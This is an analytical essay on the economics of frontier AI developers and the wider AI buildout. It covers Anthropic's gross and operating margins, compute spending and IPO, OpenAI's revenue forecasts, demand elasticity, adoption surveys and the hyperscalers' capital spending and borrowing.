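Serving costs took only 15% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, which left a gross margin of 85%. The previous year's margin was 12%. Most of the costs come after this line, as we can see by dividing up each $100 of revenue:

| Of each $100 in revenue | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $88 | $15 |
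| Partner fees and marketing | $10 | $19 |
| Compute for training, research and internal use | $103 | $36 |
| All other operating costs | $80 | $34 |
| Operating result | −$181 | −$4 |

The gross margin indicates whether an additional sale makes money, but it leaves out research, so it can't show whether the company makes money. A developer could stop research and keep most of the 85% until customers moved to a better model.

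Anthropic books the fees it pays cloud partners as sales and marketing, which makes them easy to miss. Hindustan Times reports that almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud businesses of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, which keep a share of each sale. Suppose a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $25, and serving the customer costs the developer $15. If the developer records the full $100 as revenue, its gross margin is 85%. If it records only the $75 it receives, its gross margin is 80%. It has $60 left either way, so we need to know which method each developer uses before comparing their revenue or margins.

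The cost of serving paying customers also excludes free use of Claude, which Tom's Hardware estimates cost at most $640 million in the first half of 2026. Including it would lower the gross margin for that period from 85% to 81%. Counting free use the same way in the first half of 2025 would lower the margin from 12% to 2%, so the treatment of free users matters most when a company has few paying users.

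When Anthropic's staff use Claude, the company counts the cost as research and development. This is reasonable if they use it for research, but serving costs then understate what the company spends on running its models. As AI does more of the research, a growing share of inference compute may end up in the research budget.

A shortage of compute can also make serving look cheap. Anthropic says in the filing that customer demand has consistently exceeded the compute available, and Tom's Hardware suggests that this shortage held serving costs down. A developer that can't serve everyone can favour the customers who pay most for each unit of compute, and it has little reason to cut prices. If it then serves the remaining customers with more expensive compute, it will probably earn less on them. If serving cost twice as much as usual, for instance, Anthropic's margin on an extra sale would be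 about 70% instead of 85%. The extra sales would still be profitable, but we can't assume that sales could double at the old margin.

Lower serving costs don't necessarily raise a developer's margin. Anthropic says it preserved its margins with Claude Opus 5.5 while cutting the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through better efficiency and a lower price. Customers therefore received much of the benefit.

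### Why compute's share of revenue rose

Anthropic spent 251% of its revenue on compute in the first quarter of 2025 and 48% in the second quarter of 2026. The share then rose to 58%. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) gives compute costs of $9.9 billion for the third quarter, and Sacra, which compiles data on technology companies, gives revenue of $16.956 billion. The figures for the quarters in between follow from the reported totals and growth rates. In billions of dollars:

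| Quarter | Revenue | Compute | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 251% |
| Second, 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39 | 177% |
| Third, 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | 148% |
| Fourth, 2025 | 2.04 | 2.95 | 145% |
| First, 2026 | 4.73 | 3.40 | 72% |
| Second, 2026 | 11.56 | 5.55 | 48% |
| Third, 2026 | 16.96 | 9.9 | 58% |

Anthropic attributes the long fall partly to better models, which it says are faster and cheaper to develop and serve. Timing also helped, because the company books most of its compute 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). It would therefore have ordered much of its capacity for the second quarter of 2026 when it was earning less than $1 billion a quarter. If demand exceeds expectations, revenue rises while the compute bill stays close to plan. The 48% may be due as much to a cautious forecast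 in 2025 as to efficiency in 2026.

By the third quarter, the booked capacity was no longer enough. Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which it describes as significantly more expensive than its multi-year contracts. If the short-term price was 50% higher, the same capacity would have cost $3.3 billion under multi-year contracts. The total compute bill would then have been $8.2 billion, or 48% of revenue, the same share as in the second quarter. A premium of that size could therefore explain the whole increase in compute's share of revenue. It would explain less if Anthropic was already paying for some short-term compute in the second quarter, and part of the increase could also have come from giving more compute to research.

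If the premium for short-term compute was the main cause, compute's share of revenue should fall again as cheaper long-term capacity arrives, though Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute first. Slower revenue growth would be a more lasting problem. Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Growth of 47% a quarter is about 4.6-fold a year, only a little faster than the fourfold annual growth in compute spending that Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports for Anthropic. If both rates continued, compute's share of revenue would fall only from 58% to about 50% in a year. In the year to the third quarter, revenue grew 12-fold while compute grew less than fivefold.

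Observers disagree about Anthropic's prospects. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expects the company to return to profit for a quarter or two and then slip back into losses, while thezvi expects a strong fourth quarter because of Opus 5.5. October's revenue figures don't clearly support either forecast. Anthropic's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a year, rose from $71 billion to $81 billion during the month, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). That 14% monthly growth would compound to 48% over a quarter, almost exactly the third-quarter pace.

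### Operating loss, net loss and cash

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, more than a hundred times its operating loss of $693 million. The operating loss is the cost of running the business, including research, minus revenue. The net loss also includes financing items, one of which accounted for $72.4 billion.

The item comes from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that converts into 1% of its shares. When the company is worth $100 billion, the note is worth $1 billion. If the company's value rises to $900 billion, the note is worth $9 billion, and accounting rules make the company record a loss of $8 billion. The company hasn't paid anyone, and the loss arose because its prospects improved. Existing shareholders bear a cost because they must share the gain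 with the noteholder, but the loss doesn't show whether customers cover the company's expenses. Anthropic's charge for this item was $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025.

Operating profit can also mislead. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. The quarter included a non-cash charge of about $2 billion for a programme that matches donations, which is more than the whole $1.5 billion swing, although the Tribune reports that Anthropic attributed the swing mainly to short-term compute. Adjusted operating income, which excludes such donations and employees' pay in shares, rose from $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion.

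Both accounts are partly right. The items left out of the adjusted figure rose by about $1.8 billion between the two quarters, enough to turn the profit into a loss. Expensive compute helps explain why $5.4 billion of extra revenue added only $0.3 billion to adjusted income, and why the adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%. The adjusted figure also overstates profit, because paying researchers in shares saves cash but leaves shareholders owning less of the company.

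Cash figures are harder to reinterpret than profit figures. By 30 June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so thezvi calculates that it had used up only $9.4 billion. Sacra reports that operations generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier. On this evidence, thezvi considers Anthropic profitable for the purposes that matter most.

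The good cash figures are partly due to renting. A developer that rents compute pays as it uses it, whereas one that buys chips pays at the start and spreads the expense over several years in its accounts. If it buys $10 billion of chips and expects them to last five years, its operating result falls by $2 billion in the first year, but its free cash flow falls by the full $10 billion. Anthropic has begun to buy its own chips and install them in rented data centres, a programme it calls Anthropic Direct. This could soon improve its operating result, by lowering operating costs, while reducing its free cash flow.

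### The November listing

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above its target range of $70 to $78, and trading began on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that the sale raised $93.5 billion, of which it received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders the rest. Earlier reports of about $81 billion left out extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. Seven companies bought a further $26 billion of shares privately at the same price: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Several of them sell chips or cloud computing to Anthropic, so some of this money will go back to them as payment for compute.

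Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day of trading at $97.17, 17% above the offering price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) puts the company's market value at the close at $1.3 trillion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) also gives a value of $1.8 trillion, which includes shares that Anthropic may still have to issue, for example to employees with stock options.

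The first-day rise followed a fall in expectations. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth as much as $2 trillion. They lowered this to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a briefing on the company's finances, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after share prices fell across the technology sector in November.

A high share price shows that investors expect large profits later, but not that Anthropic has earned back its spending. The company would have to make $65 billion a year for its profits to equal 5% of its $1.3 trillion valuation. Its adjusted operating income in the third quarter was equivalent to $10 billion a year.

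The sale brought Anthropic's cash to roughly $250 billion before fees, including the $132 billion it held at the end of September. Without any revenue, that would pay for more than six years of compute at the third-quarter rate, or about 20 months if the compute bill kept growing fourfold a year. The company has also signed long-term compute contracts worth several times its cash. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that its annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for them.

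### OpenAI's revenue and cash forecasts

Outsiders know less about OpenAI's finances than about Anthropic's, because OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus. Even reports of its revenue in September 2026 differ. OpenAI reportedly gave investors a figure of about $50 billion a year, while Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported annual recurring revenue of nearly $70 billion at the end of the month. Both figures are run rates, not money OpenAI received during a year.

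The lower figure fits the other evidence better. Epoch AI (2026) put the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August. Anthropic's was about $65 billion in July, which leaves roughly $40 billion for OpenAI. To reach $50 billion by the end of September, OpenAI would have had to grow about 25% in a month or two. To reach $70 billion, it would have had to grow 75%. According to The Paypers, OpenAI also told investors it expected a run rate of $70 billion by the end of 2026. The higher figure may be this forecast mistaken for current revenue, or it may be based on a broader definition, such as one that includes signed contracts customers haven't begun to pay for.

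Treating a run rate as revenue causes large errors when a company grows this fast. Anthropic's run rate at the end of October was $81 billion, but it had received only about $35 billion in the 12 months to September. Costs should also be compared with revenue from the same period. Anthropic's third-quarter compute costs were 58% of its revenue that quarter, but scaled up to a year, they come to 49% of October's run rate.

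OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from about $20 billion at the start of 2026 to $50 billion in September, a pace that would multiply it by about 3.4 in a year. Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute spending roughly triples each year. If both rates continued, compute spending as a share of revenue would fall by only about an eighth each year, so growth alone would bring the company to break-even slowly.

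The forecasts imply large losses for years. *천문학적 AI 투자⋯美 빅테크, 어디에 얼마나 쓰나* (정, 2026), a report for the South Korean news site iNews24, gives a projected total free cash flow of minus $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. The stated reason is that the cost of computing for growing use will cancel out much of the growth in revenue. The average outflow would be about $56 billion a year, which is more than OpenAI's run rate in September 2026.

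A five-year total doesn't show when, or whether, the company expects to break even. OpenAI could lose a total of $278 billion by losing about $56 billion every year, or by losing $30 billion, $80 billion, $110 billion and $70 billion and then making $12 billion in 2030. The models eventually earn enough to pay for their successors only in the second case.

The measure of profit a forecast uses also matters. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's "optimistic" projection in December 2025 was a loss of $5.2 billion for that year before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. The operating loss in its prospectus was over $8 billion. Part of the gap may come from costs that the first measure leaves out, so the gap doesn't show how far the projection missed.

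OpenAI will need outside money to cover an outflow of $278 billion. It is reportedly seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If it raised the whole amount by selling shares at that valuation, the new investors would own about 18% of the company.

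## Judging whether customers will keep paying

Anthropic and OpenAI can cover their costs only if customers spend several times more on AI every year. Software progress helps by reducing the compute a task takes, which makes customers cheaper to serve. But it also makes covering costs harder, because rivals find or copy the same savings and can then sell the same capability for less.

Suppose a developer charges $10 for a task that costs $2 to serve. Better software halves that cost, raising the margin from $8 to $9. A few months later, a rival offers an equally good model at $6 a task. If the developer matches that price, its margin falls to $5, less than before the software improved. Its total profit ends up higher only if customers buy many more tasks at the lower price.

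### The break-even rise in usage

Revenue is the price per task times usage. If the price falls by a fraction d, usage must grow by a factor of more than 1/(1 − d) for revenue to grow. After a 40% cut, that factor is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, so usage must rise by more than about 67%. If the price falls fivefold in a year, about the rate that *The Price of Progress* found for science questions, usage must grow fivefold to keep revenue the same and 15-fold to triple it.

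Economists describe the response of usage to price by its elasticity, ε. If ε is constant, multiplying the price by p multiplies usage by p^(−ε) and revenue by p^(1−ε). A 40% price cut then has these effects:

| Price elasticity | Change in usage | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +29% | −23% |
| 1 | +67% | None |
| 1.5 | +115% | +29% |
| 2 | +178% | +67% |

Past sales are a poor guide to the elasticity, because models improved and new customers arrived while prices fell. If usage triples after a 40% price cut, the elasticity appears to be 2.2. But if usage would have doubled anyway, the cut caused only a 1.5-fold increase, and the true elasticity is 0.8. Revenue still grew in that case, but by less than it would have without the cut. A developer could avoid this error by offering the lower price to a random selection of customers and comparing them with the rest.

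A developer's revenue can rise while its demand for chips falls. Suppose software halves the compute needed per task, the price per task falls by 40% and usage rises by 80%. Revenue grows by 8%, but the developer needs 10% less compute. Its total compute grows only if usage rises by a larger percentage than efficiency.

### Whether efficiency draws in more compute

This question became prominent in early 2025, after DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models. Many commentators predicted that developers would need fewer chips. Others, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases its total consumption.

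Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* reaches Nadella's conclusion but rejects the analogy. Economists dispute whether the paradox applies to modern energy markets, and better fuel economy in cars tends to lower costs without increasing total fuel use. The essay, which gives one researcher's view, relies instead on the elasticity of substitution between AI and other goods. When AI gets cheaper, buyers spend a larger share of their money on it if this elasticity is above 1, and a smaller share if it is below 1.

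The essay gives two reasons to expect the share to rise. Better algorithms make very large training runs more attractive by increasing the capability a developer can expect from them. Cheaper AI services can also replace other inputs, especially human labour. Spending on AI compute did rise more than a thousandfold during the recent period of rapid algorithmic progress, so efficiency doesn't always reduce spending. But this doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase, because investors were also responding to new capabilities and to expectations of later profits.

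The argument fails if buyers run out of new uses. Between 1945 and 2006, the cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold. As a share of the economy, US spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then declined. Epoch AI suggests that markets became saturated, just as someone who already has a phone gains little from a second. If AI stopped improving at roughly the level of a good chatbot, further efficiency gains would mostly reduce the number of chips needed to run it.

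This outcome is avoidable if AI can do the work of employees. Wages and other pay make up about 60% of the US economy, compared with about 0.6% for computing hardware, so hardware spending has room to grow about a hundredfold. The prediction that compute spending will rise therefore depends mainly on whether AI replaces labour, and only partly on how quickly AI gets cheaper.

### How long a lead lasts

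A developer can charge a premium only while customers can't get the same capability elsewhere, and open-weight models limit how long that lasts. Epoch AI found that open models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026, compared with three months in its earlier analysis of 2023 to 2025. For each day, it counted back to the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model.

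Four months is probably too short, because this method treats a statistical tie as catching up. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 ECI points, which is about seven months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports lags of six to seven months in cyber skills and about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly. Open models do worse on private tests than on public ones, and *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show.

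Suppose the developer in the first example sells a million tasks a month for a year, with a margin of $9 per task during its lead and $5 afterwards. It would earn $76 million with a four-month lead and $88 million with a seven-month lead. But if the lead lasted four months and the price cut that followed increased usage by 67%, it would earn about $103 million. In this case, customers' response to the lower price matters more than three extra months of lead.

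Customers don't need the best model for every task. According to Big Technology, businesses are trying to control their AI costs by sending work to capable standard models, and SAP's chief executive says the software company doesn't always need the best model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that two Chinese open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

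A developer can lose much of its revenue without losing any customers when those customers move routine work to cheaper models. If a company moves 70% of its tasks to a model that costs a tenth as much, its total bill falls by 63%, and the original developer loses 70% of its revenue from that company. To recover that revenue, the developer would have to sell the company 3.3 times as much of the remaining, harder work.

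The largest customers can also build their own tools. Hindustan Times reports that Meta and Microsoft, which spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's models, have been pushing staff towards internal alternatives. Closed rivals can also take sales before any open model catches up. Daily use of OpenAI's coding tool Codex rose tenfold between early August and late October 2026.

### Claims of excess demand

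Developers, however, say they have more customers than their chips can serve. Anthropic made this claim in its prospectus. According to Inc. Russia, Matt Murphy, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, similarly says that a shortage of compute is holding the market back, and that the market's economics wouldn't change if models improved 20 to 30% more slowly.

Anthropic and Menlo both have an interest in the claim, since Anthropic made it while selling shares and Menlo's stake in Anthropic is worth about $14 billion. Rising chip rents are better evidence, because somebody has to pay them. They show that compute is scarce, but not that end customers are causing the shortage. About two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, so competition between developers to build the next model could be causing much of the shortage.

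Excess demand also depends on the price. A developer without enough chips could raise its price until demand matched supply, and that price would show how much customers value the service. Price cuts during a shortage suggest that the developer fears losing customers to rivals, or that better software has freed capacity. If software cuts the compute per task by 40%, the same chips can handle 67% more tasks. A developer that passes on the whole saving to customers and sells all its capacity earns the same revenue as before, and needs more chips to grow.

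### Adoption and spending

The broadest record of adoption comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts the share of businesses using AI at 17.3% in early November 2025 and 24.6% around the start of October 2026. The later figure is slightly higher than businesses expected. In the surveys from December to May, 20 to 23% expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

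These figures don't continue the older series. Until November 2025 the survey asked about AI used in producing goods or services, and it now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so joining the two series would make a change of wording look like a surge in adoption. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charts both series by firm size. Among firms with at least 250 employees, adoption was about 13% in September 2025 under the old question and 40.7% in the latest data under the new one.

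The number of users is also a poor guide to revenue. The share of businesses using AI grew about 1.4-fold in eleven months, while Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in a year. Much of the revenue growth must have come from customers who spent more or switched from other developers. Many users pay little or nothing. In a survey of graduates of a Goldman Sachs business programme, reported in the Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026), 86% used AI, and 73% of those users relied on free tools or spent less than $100 a month.

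Whether businesses keep increasing their spending on AI should depend on what they gain from it. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a May and June survey of 1,719 people by McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI. The share whose organisations were expanding AI across the business rose from 38% to 44% in a year, but the share who credited AI with any contribution to operating earnings stayed at 37%. Only 6% both credited it with at least 5% of those earnings and described its value as significant, the same share as a year before.

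By contrast, 80% said AI had made them personally more productive. Both results are opinions, and many employees can't see how a tool affects the company's accounts. The 37% might also be gaining more than they did a year ago, which a count of respondents wouldn't show. Still, if large gains were spreading through these organisations, the 6% figure should have risen.

In the survey, 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. One in five said their organisation limits its use of AI because of operating costs. But 60% expect their organisation to invest more in AI in the coming year, so most buyers are not yet cutting back.

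### One company's bill

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a mid-sized business software company's records of both AI use and output, which surveys lack. In June 2025 the company set its engineers the goal of doubling the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) they completed. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

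He and colleagues studied a company where pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of the rise came from AI, they compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, using colleagues in the same months to remove company-wide changes. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain. Developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, so the exact size is uncertain, and some other methods give much smaller effects. The company had many new projects and no limits on AI spending, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

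Spending on Anthropic's Claude Code grew much faster than output. It rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold, so spending per pull request rose from roughly $1.60 to $19. Part of the increase probably reflects a switch from another tool, Cursor, whose cost the figures exclude.

The higher bill could still be worth paying. If a developer costs the company $15,000 a month, $856 is less than 6% of that, and even a modest gain in useful output would cover it. But another 20-fold increase would bring the bill to about $17,000, more than the developer costs. A company would pay that only if AI replaced developers or did valuable work that its staff could not. So spending can't keep growing as fast as it did in the past year for long if AI only helps existing staff.

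### From code to finished products

More code is useful to a company only if it leads to something the company can sell or use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The estimates below combine the effects of automatic code completion, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

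| Stage | Output after adopting the tools, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

The gain shrinks at almost every step towards a finished product. The next step to measure would be sales, for which the closest available substitute is data from app marketplaces. The number of new apps has increased since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. The new apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use, where gains could be larger.

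The likely reason is that people still do some of the steps. Suppose a release takes 40 hours of coding and 60 hours of planning, review and testing. If AI makes coding five times as fast, the total falls from 100 hours to 68, and output rises by 47%. Even if coding took no time, output would rise by only 67%.

In He et al.'s study of one company, pull requests grew 3.1-fold while reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, so the company may have safely removed part of the review bottleneck. But that measure misses slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

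Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, well below the threshold of 1 in Epoch AI's argument. If buyers combined AI and labour with that elasticity, a tenfold fall in the price of AI would cut the ratio of AI spending to labour spending by a factor of 5.6. With an elasticity of 2, the same fall would raise the ratio tenfold. The low estimate describes recent tools in one industry, and AI that could also handle review and testing would be a much better substitute for people. For AI spending to keep growing as prices fall, developers probably need models that can review and test code as well as write it.

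Companies may also need years to reorganise around AI. The economist Diane Coyle, quoted in Emirates 24/7's *The $30 trillion AI question*, says earlier revolutionary technologies usually took about 10 to 50 years to affect productivity. Weak productivity gains in 2026 could therefore be followed by large ones, but buyers would have to keep paying in the meantime.

### A measure of lasting demand

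Total revenue can't distinguish satisfied customers from new ones who are still experimenting. A better measure is how much the same customers spend over time:

1. Group customers by the quarter in which they first paid.
2. Add up each group's spending one and two years later, counting customers who left as zero.
3. Separate changes in price from changes in the number of tasks.
4. Check whether spending holds up on tasks that a cheaper model can now do equally well.

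Suppose two developers each increase revenue from $100 million to $300 million in a year. At one, last year's customers now spend $180 million and new customers spend $120 million. At the other, last year's customers spend $70 million and new ones $230 million. If neither gained any more customers and existing customers' spending kept changing at the same rate, the first developer's revenue would grow by 80% the following year and the second's would fall by 30%.

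Repeat spending can still mislead if managers order staff to use AI, as at the company with the doubling target. Buyers should therefore also track their total cost per product released or customer problem solved, including what they pay for AI and for checking its work. If that cost is lower than it was without AI, they have a reason to renew even after the enthusiasm fades. Counting pull requests is not enough, since developers can produce twice as many without the company selling anything more.

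## Judging whether total investment can keep growing

Someone has to pay for data centres before they bring in revenue, even if customers keep spending more on AI. Most of that money comes from five hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their combined capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, rose from $97 billion in 2020 to $416 billion in 2025, and they forecast $801 billion for 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026). Investment can keep growing only if the new data centres eventually earn a return, and if investors and lenders will finance them until then.

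### The revenue that a year of capex needs

Suppose an investor puts K dollars into an asset that lasts n years and wants a return of r a year. The asset then has to bring in this much revenue every year:

revenue = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n)) + operating costs

Like a mortgage payment, the first term repays the capital in equal yearly amounts, with interest at rate r. Assets with different lifetimes need separate payments.

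Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the cost of a 200-megawatt AI campus at $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for chips and other computing equipment, and $2.6 billion for buildings and power. Dividing $800 billion of capex in the same way gives about $550 billion for equipment and $250 billion for buildings and power. At that cost the money would build about 19.5 gigawatts of capacity, whose electricity would cost roughly $12 billion a year at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. If we assume $40 billion a year for all operating costs, buildings that last 20 years and a required return of 10%, the result depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts:

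| Life of equipment | Yearly payment, equipment | Yearly payment, buildings and power | Operating costs | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $221 billion | $29 billion | $40 billion | $291 billion |
| 5 years | $145 billion | $29 billion | $40 billion | $215 billion |
| 7 years | $113 billion | $29 billion | $40 billion | $182 billion |

Shortening the equipment's life from seven years to three raises the revenue needed by 60%. The required return matters less. Raising it from 10% to 15% adds only about $30 billion if the equipment lasts five years.

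Peck (2026), in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, writes that chips lose their value after around five years. They may still work, but they have to compete with newer ones. If price-performance grows 1.49 times a year, a dollar of new chips delivers 7.3 times as much after five years, so an old chip can earn only about a seventh of its original rent. Assuming equal yearly payments therefore understates how much the equipment has to earn in the early years. If the rent falls by a factor of 1.49 every year, the equipment has to earn $258 billion in its first year, compared with $145 billion under equal payments, and the total for that year rises from $215 billion to $327 billion. Shortages like the one in 2026 help owners by keeping rents on old chips high.

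All these figures are for one year's capex. If the five companies spent $800 billion every year from 2026 to 2030, they would eventually need almost $1.1 trillion of revenue a year, even with equal payments. Only money from final customers should count towards that revenue. When a business pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic passes $40 of it to Google for compute, the two companies together report $140 of revenue, but the industry has received only $100. Some capex pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and needs no AI revenue.

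### Published estimates of the revenue needed

Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, makes the same kind of calculation for the whole US buildout. According to Emirates 24/7, he estimates in his October 2026 revision that investment will total about $9 trillion from 2025 to 2032, and that the sector will need about $3.55 trillion of annual revenue by 2032 to earn a 10% return. That is 39 cents of annual revenue for each dollar invested, compared with 27 cents in the calculation above that assumes equipment lasts five years. His figure may be higher because he assumes shorter equipment lives or higher operating costs, or includes developers' research spending.

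His September draft gave a slightly higher figure, $3.7 trillion. According to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*, he compared it with the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, about $100 billion, which would have to grow roughly 80% a year to reach it. The revised figure of $3.55 trillion requires about the same growth, 81% a year over six years, since (3,550 / 100)^(1/6) is 1.81.

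The consultancy Bain says that hyperscalers and others in the AI race have to find more than $4.2 trillion of new revenue in the next five years. It isn't clear from press reports whether this is a total for the five years or a yearly amount by the end of them. An earlier estimate from J.P. Morgan was far lower. Tom's Hardware's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend* gives it as $650 billion a year, for a 10% return on investment through 2030. Starting each estimate from $100 billion in 2026 gives these growth rates:

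| Estimate | Revenue needed | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| J.P. Morgan | $650 billion a year, if reached by 2030 | 60% |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, October | $3.55 trillion a year by 2032 | 81% |
| Bain, read as a five-year total | $4.2 trillion in all, above today's level | 87% |
| Bain, read as a yearly amount | $4.2 trillion a year by 2031, above today's level | 112% |

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have recently grown faster than any of these rates, but sustaining that growth for four to six years from a much larger base would be difficult. If revenue tripled in 2027, the growth needed to reach Van Nieuwerburgh's figure would fall to 64% a year after that. The starting revenue is also too low, because it excludes what Google, Microsoft and others earn by selling AI directly. If the sector already earned $200 billion from final customers, the growth needed from 2026 would be 62% a year.

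Peck reports a more pessimistic analysis by the Stanford economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings. They find that since 2024 the hyperscalers, including SpaceX, have spent nearly $1 trillion more than they have taken in from AI, and that AI revenue would have to triple or quadruple next year and every year after that for a decade. The claim can't be literal, since tripling ten times would multiply revenue by about 59,000. Presumably revenue has to reach three or four times its present level next year and stay there, which is demanding but possible.

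### What the hyperscalers can pay for themselves

For years the hyperscalers paid for their data centres out of the cash that their other businesses produced. The Irish Times' figures, which come from Van Nieuwerburgh's paper, imply the following for the five companies together:

| | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $252 billion | $603 billion | $708 billion |
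| Capex | $97 billion | $416 billion | $801 billion |
| Capex as a share of cash from operations | 38% | 69% | 113% |

A company that spends 38% of its cash from operations on capex can more than double its capex without borrowing. Once it spends all of that cash on capex, capex can grow only as fast as the cash does, unless the company raises money from outside. In 2026, capex is growing 93% and cash from operations 17%.

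Liberty Street Economics' *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, dates the crossing earlier, to the third quarter of 2025. It compares capex with the largest technology companies' operating earnings rather than their cash flow. This may explain the earlier date, because such companies' earnings are usually lower than their cash flow once depreciation is deducted.

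In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's operations produced $42.3 billion in cash and its capex was $51.4 billion, so its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, according to Arab 48's *ألفابت" تنفق 51.4 مليار دولار في ربع واحد لتوسيع بنيتها التحتية* (2026). It still made a net profit of $26.2 billion. Meta's free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion a year earlier to minus $2.1 billion, according to 정. Microsoft's was still positive at $18.6 billion, but it fell 27% over the year, according to Ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*.

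The available comparison for Amazon covers the full year, and the Irish Times puts its capex at 36% above its cash from operations. With a capex budget of about $220 billion, the shortfall is $58 billion, or roughly $15 billion a quarter. Adding this to the other three companies' results gives a combined shortfall of about $7 billion a quarter. Companies of this size can easily borrow that much, but the gap would widen quickly if capex kept doubling.

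Bank of America expects the cash shortfall to widen more slowly. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the bank forecasts hyperscaler capex of up to $1,163 billion in 2027 and a shortfall of about $163 billion. If the forecast covers the same five companies, their cash from operations would have to rise by about 40%. If that cash rose by 17% again, the shortfall would be around $330 billion.

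### Debt, leases and money from suppliers

The five companies sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* reports that Alphabet raised $28.7 billion in debt and $12.4 billion in stock in the third quarter. The total was more than four times its cash shortfall for the quarter.

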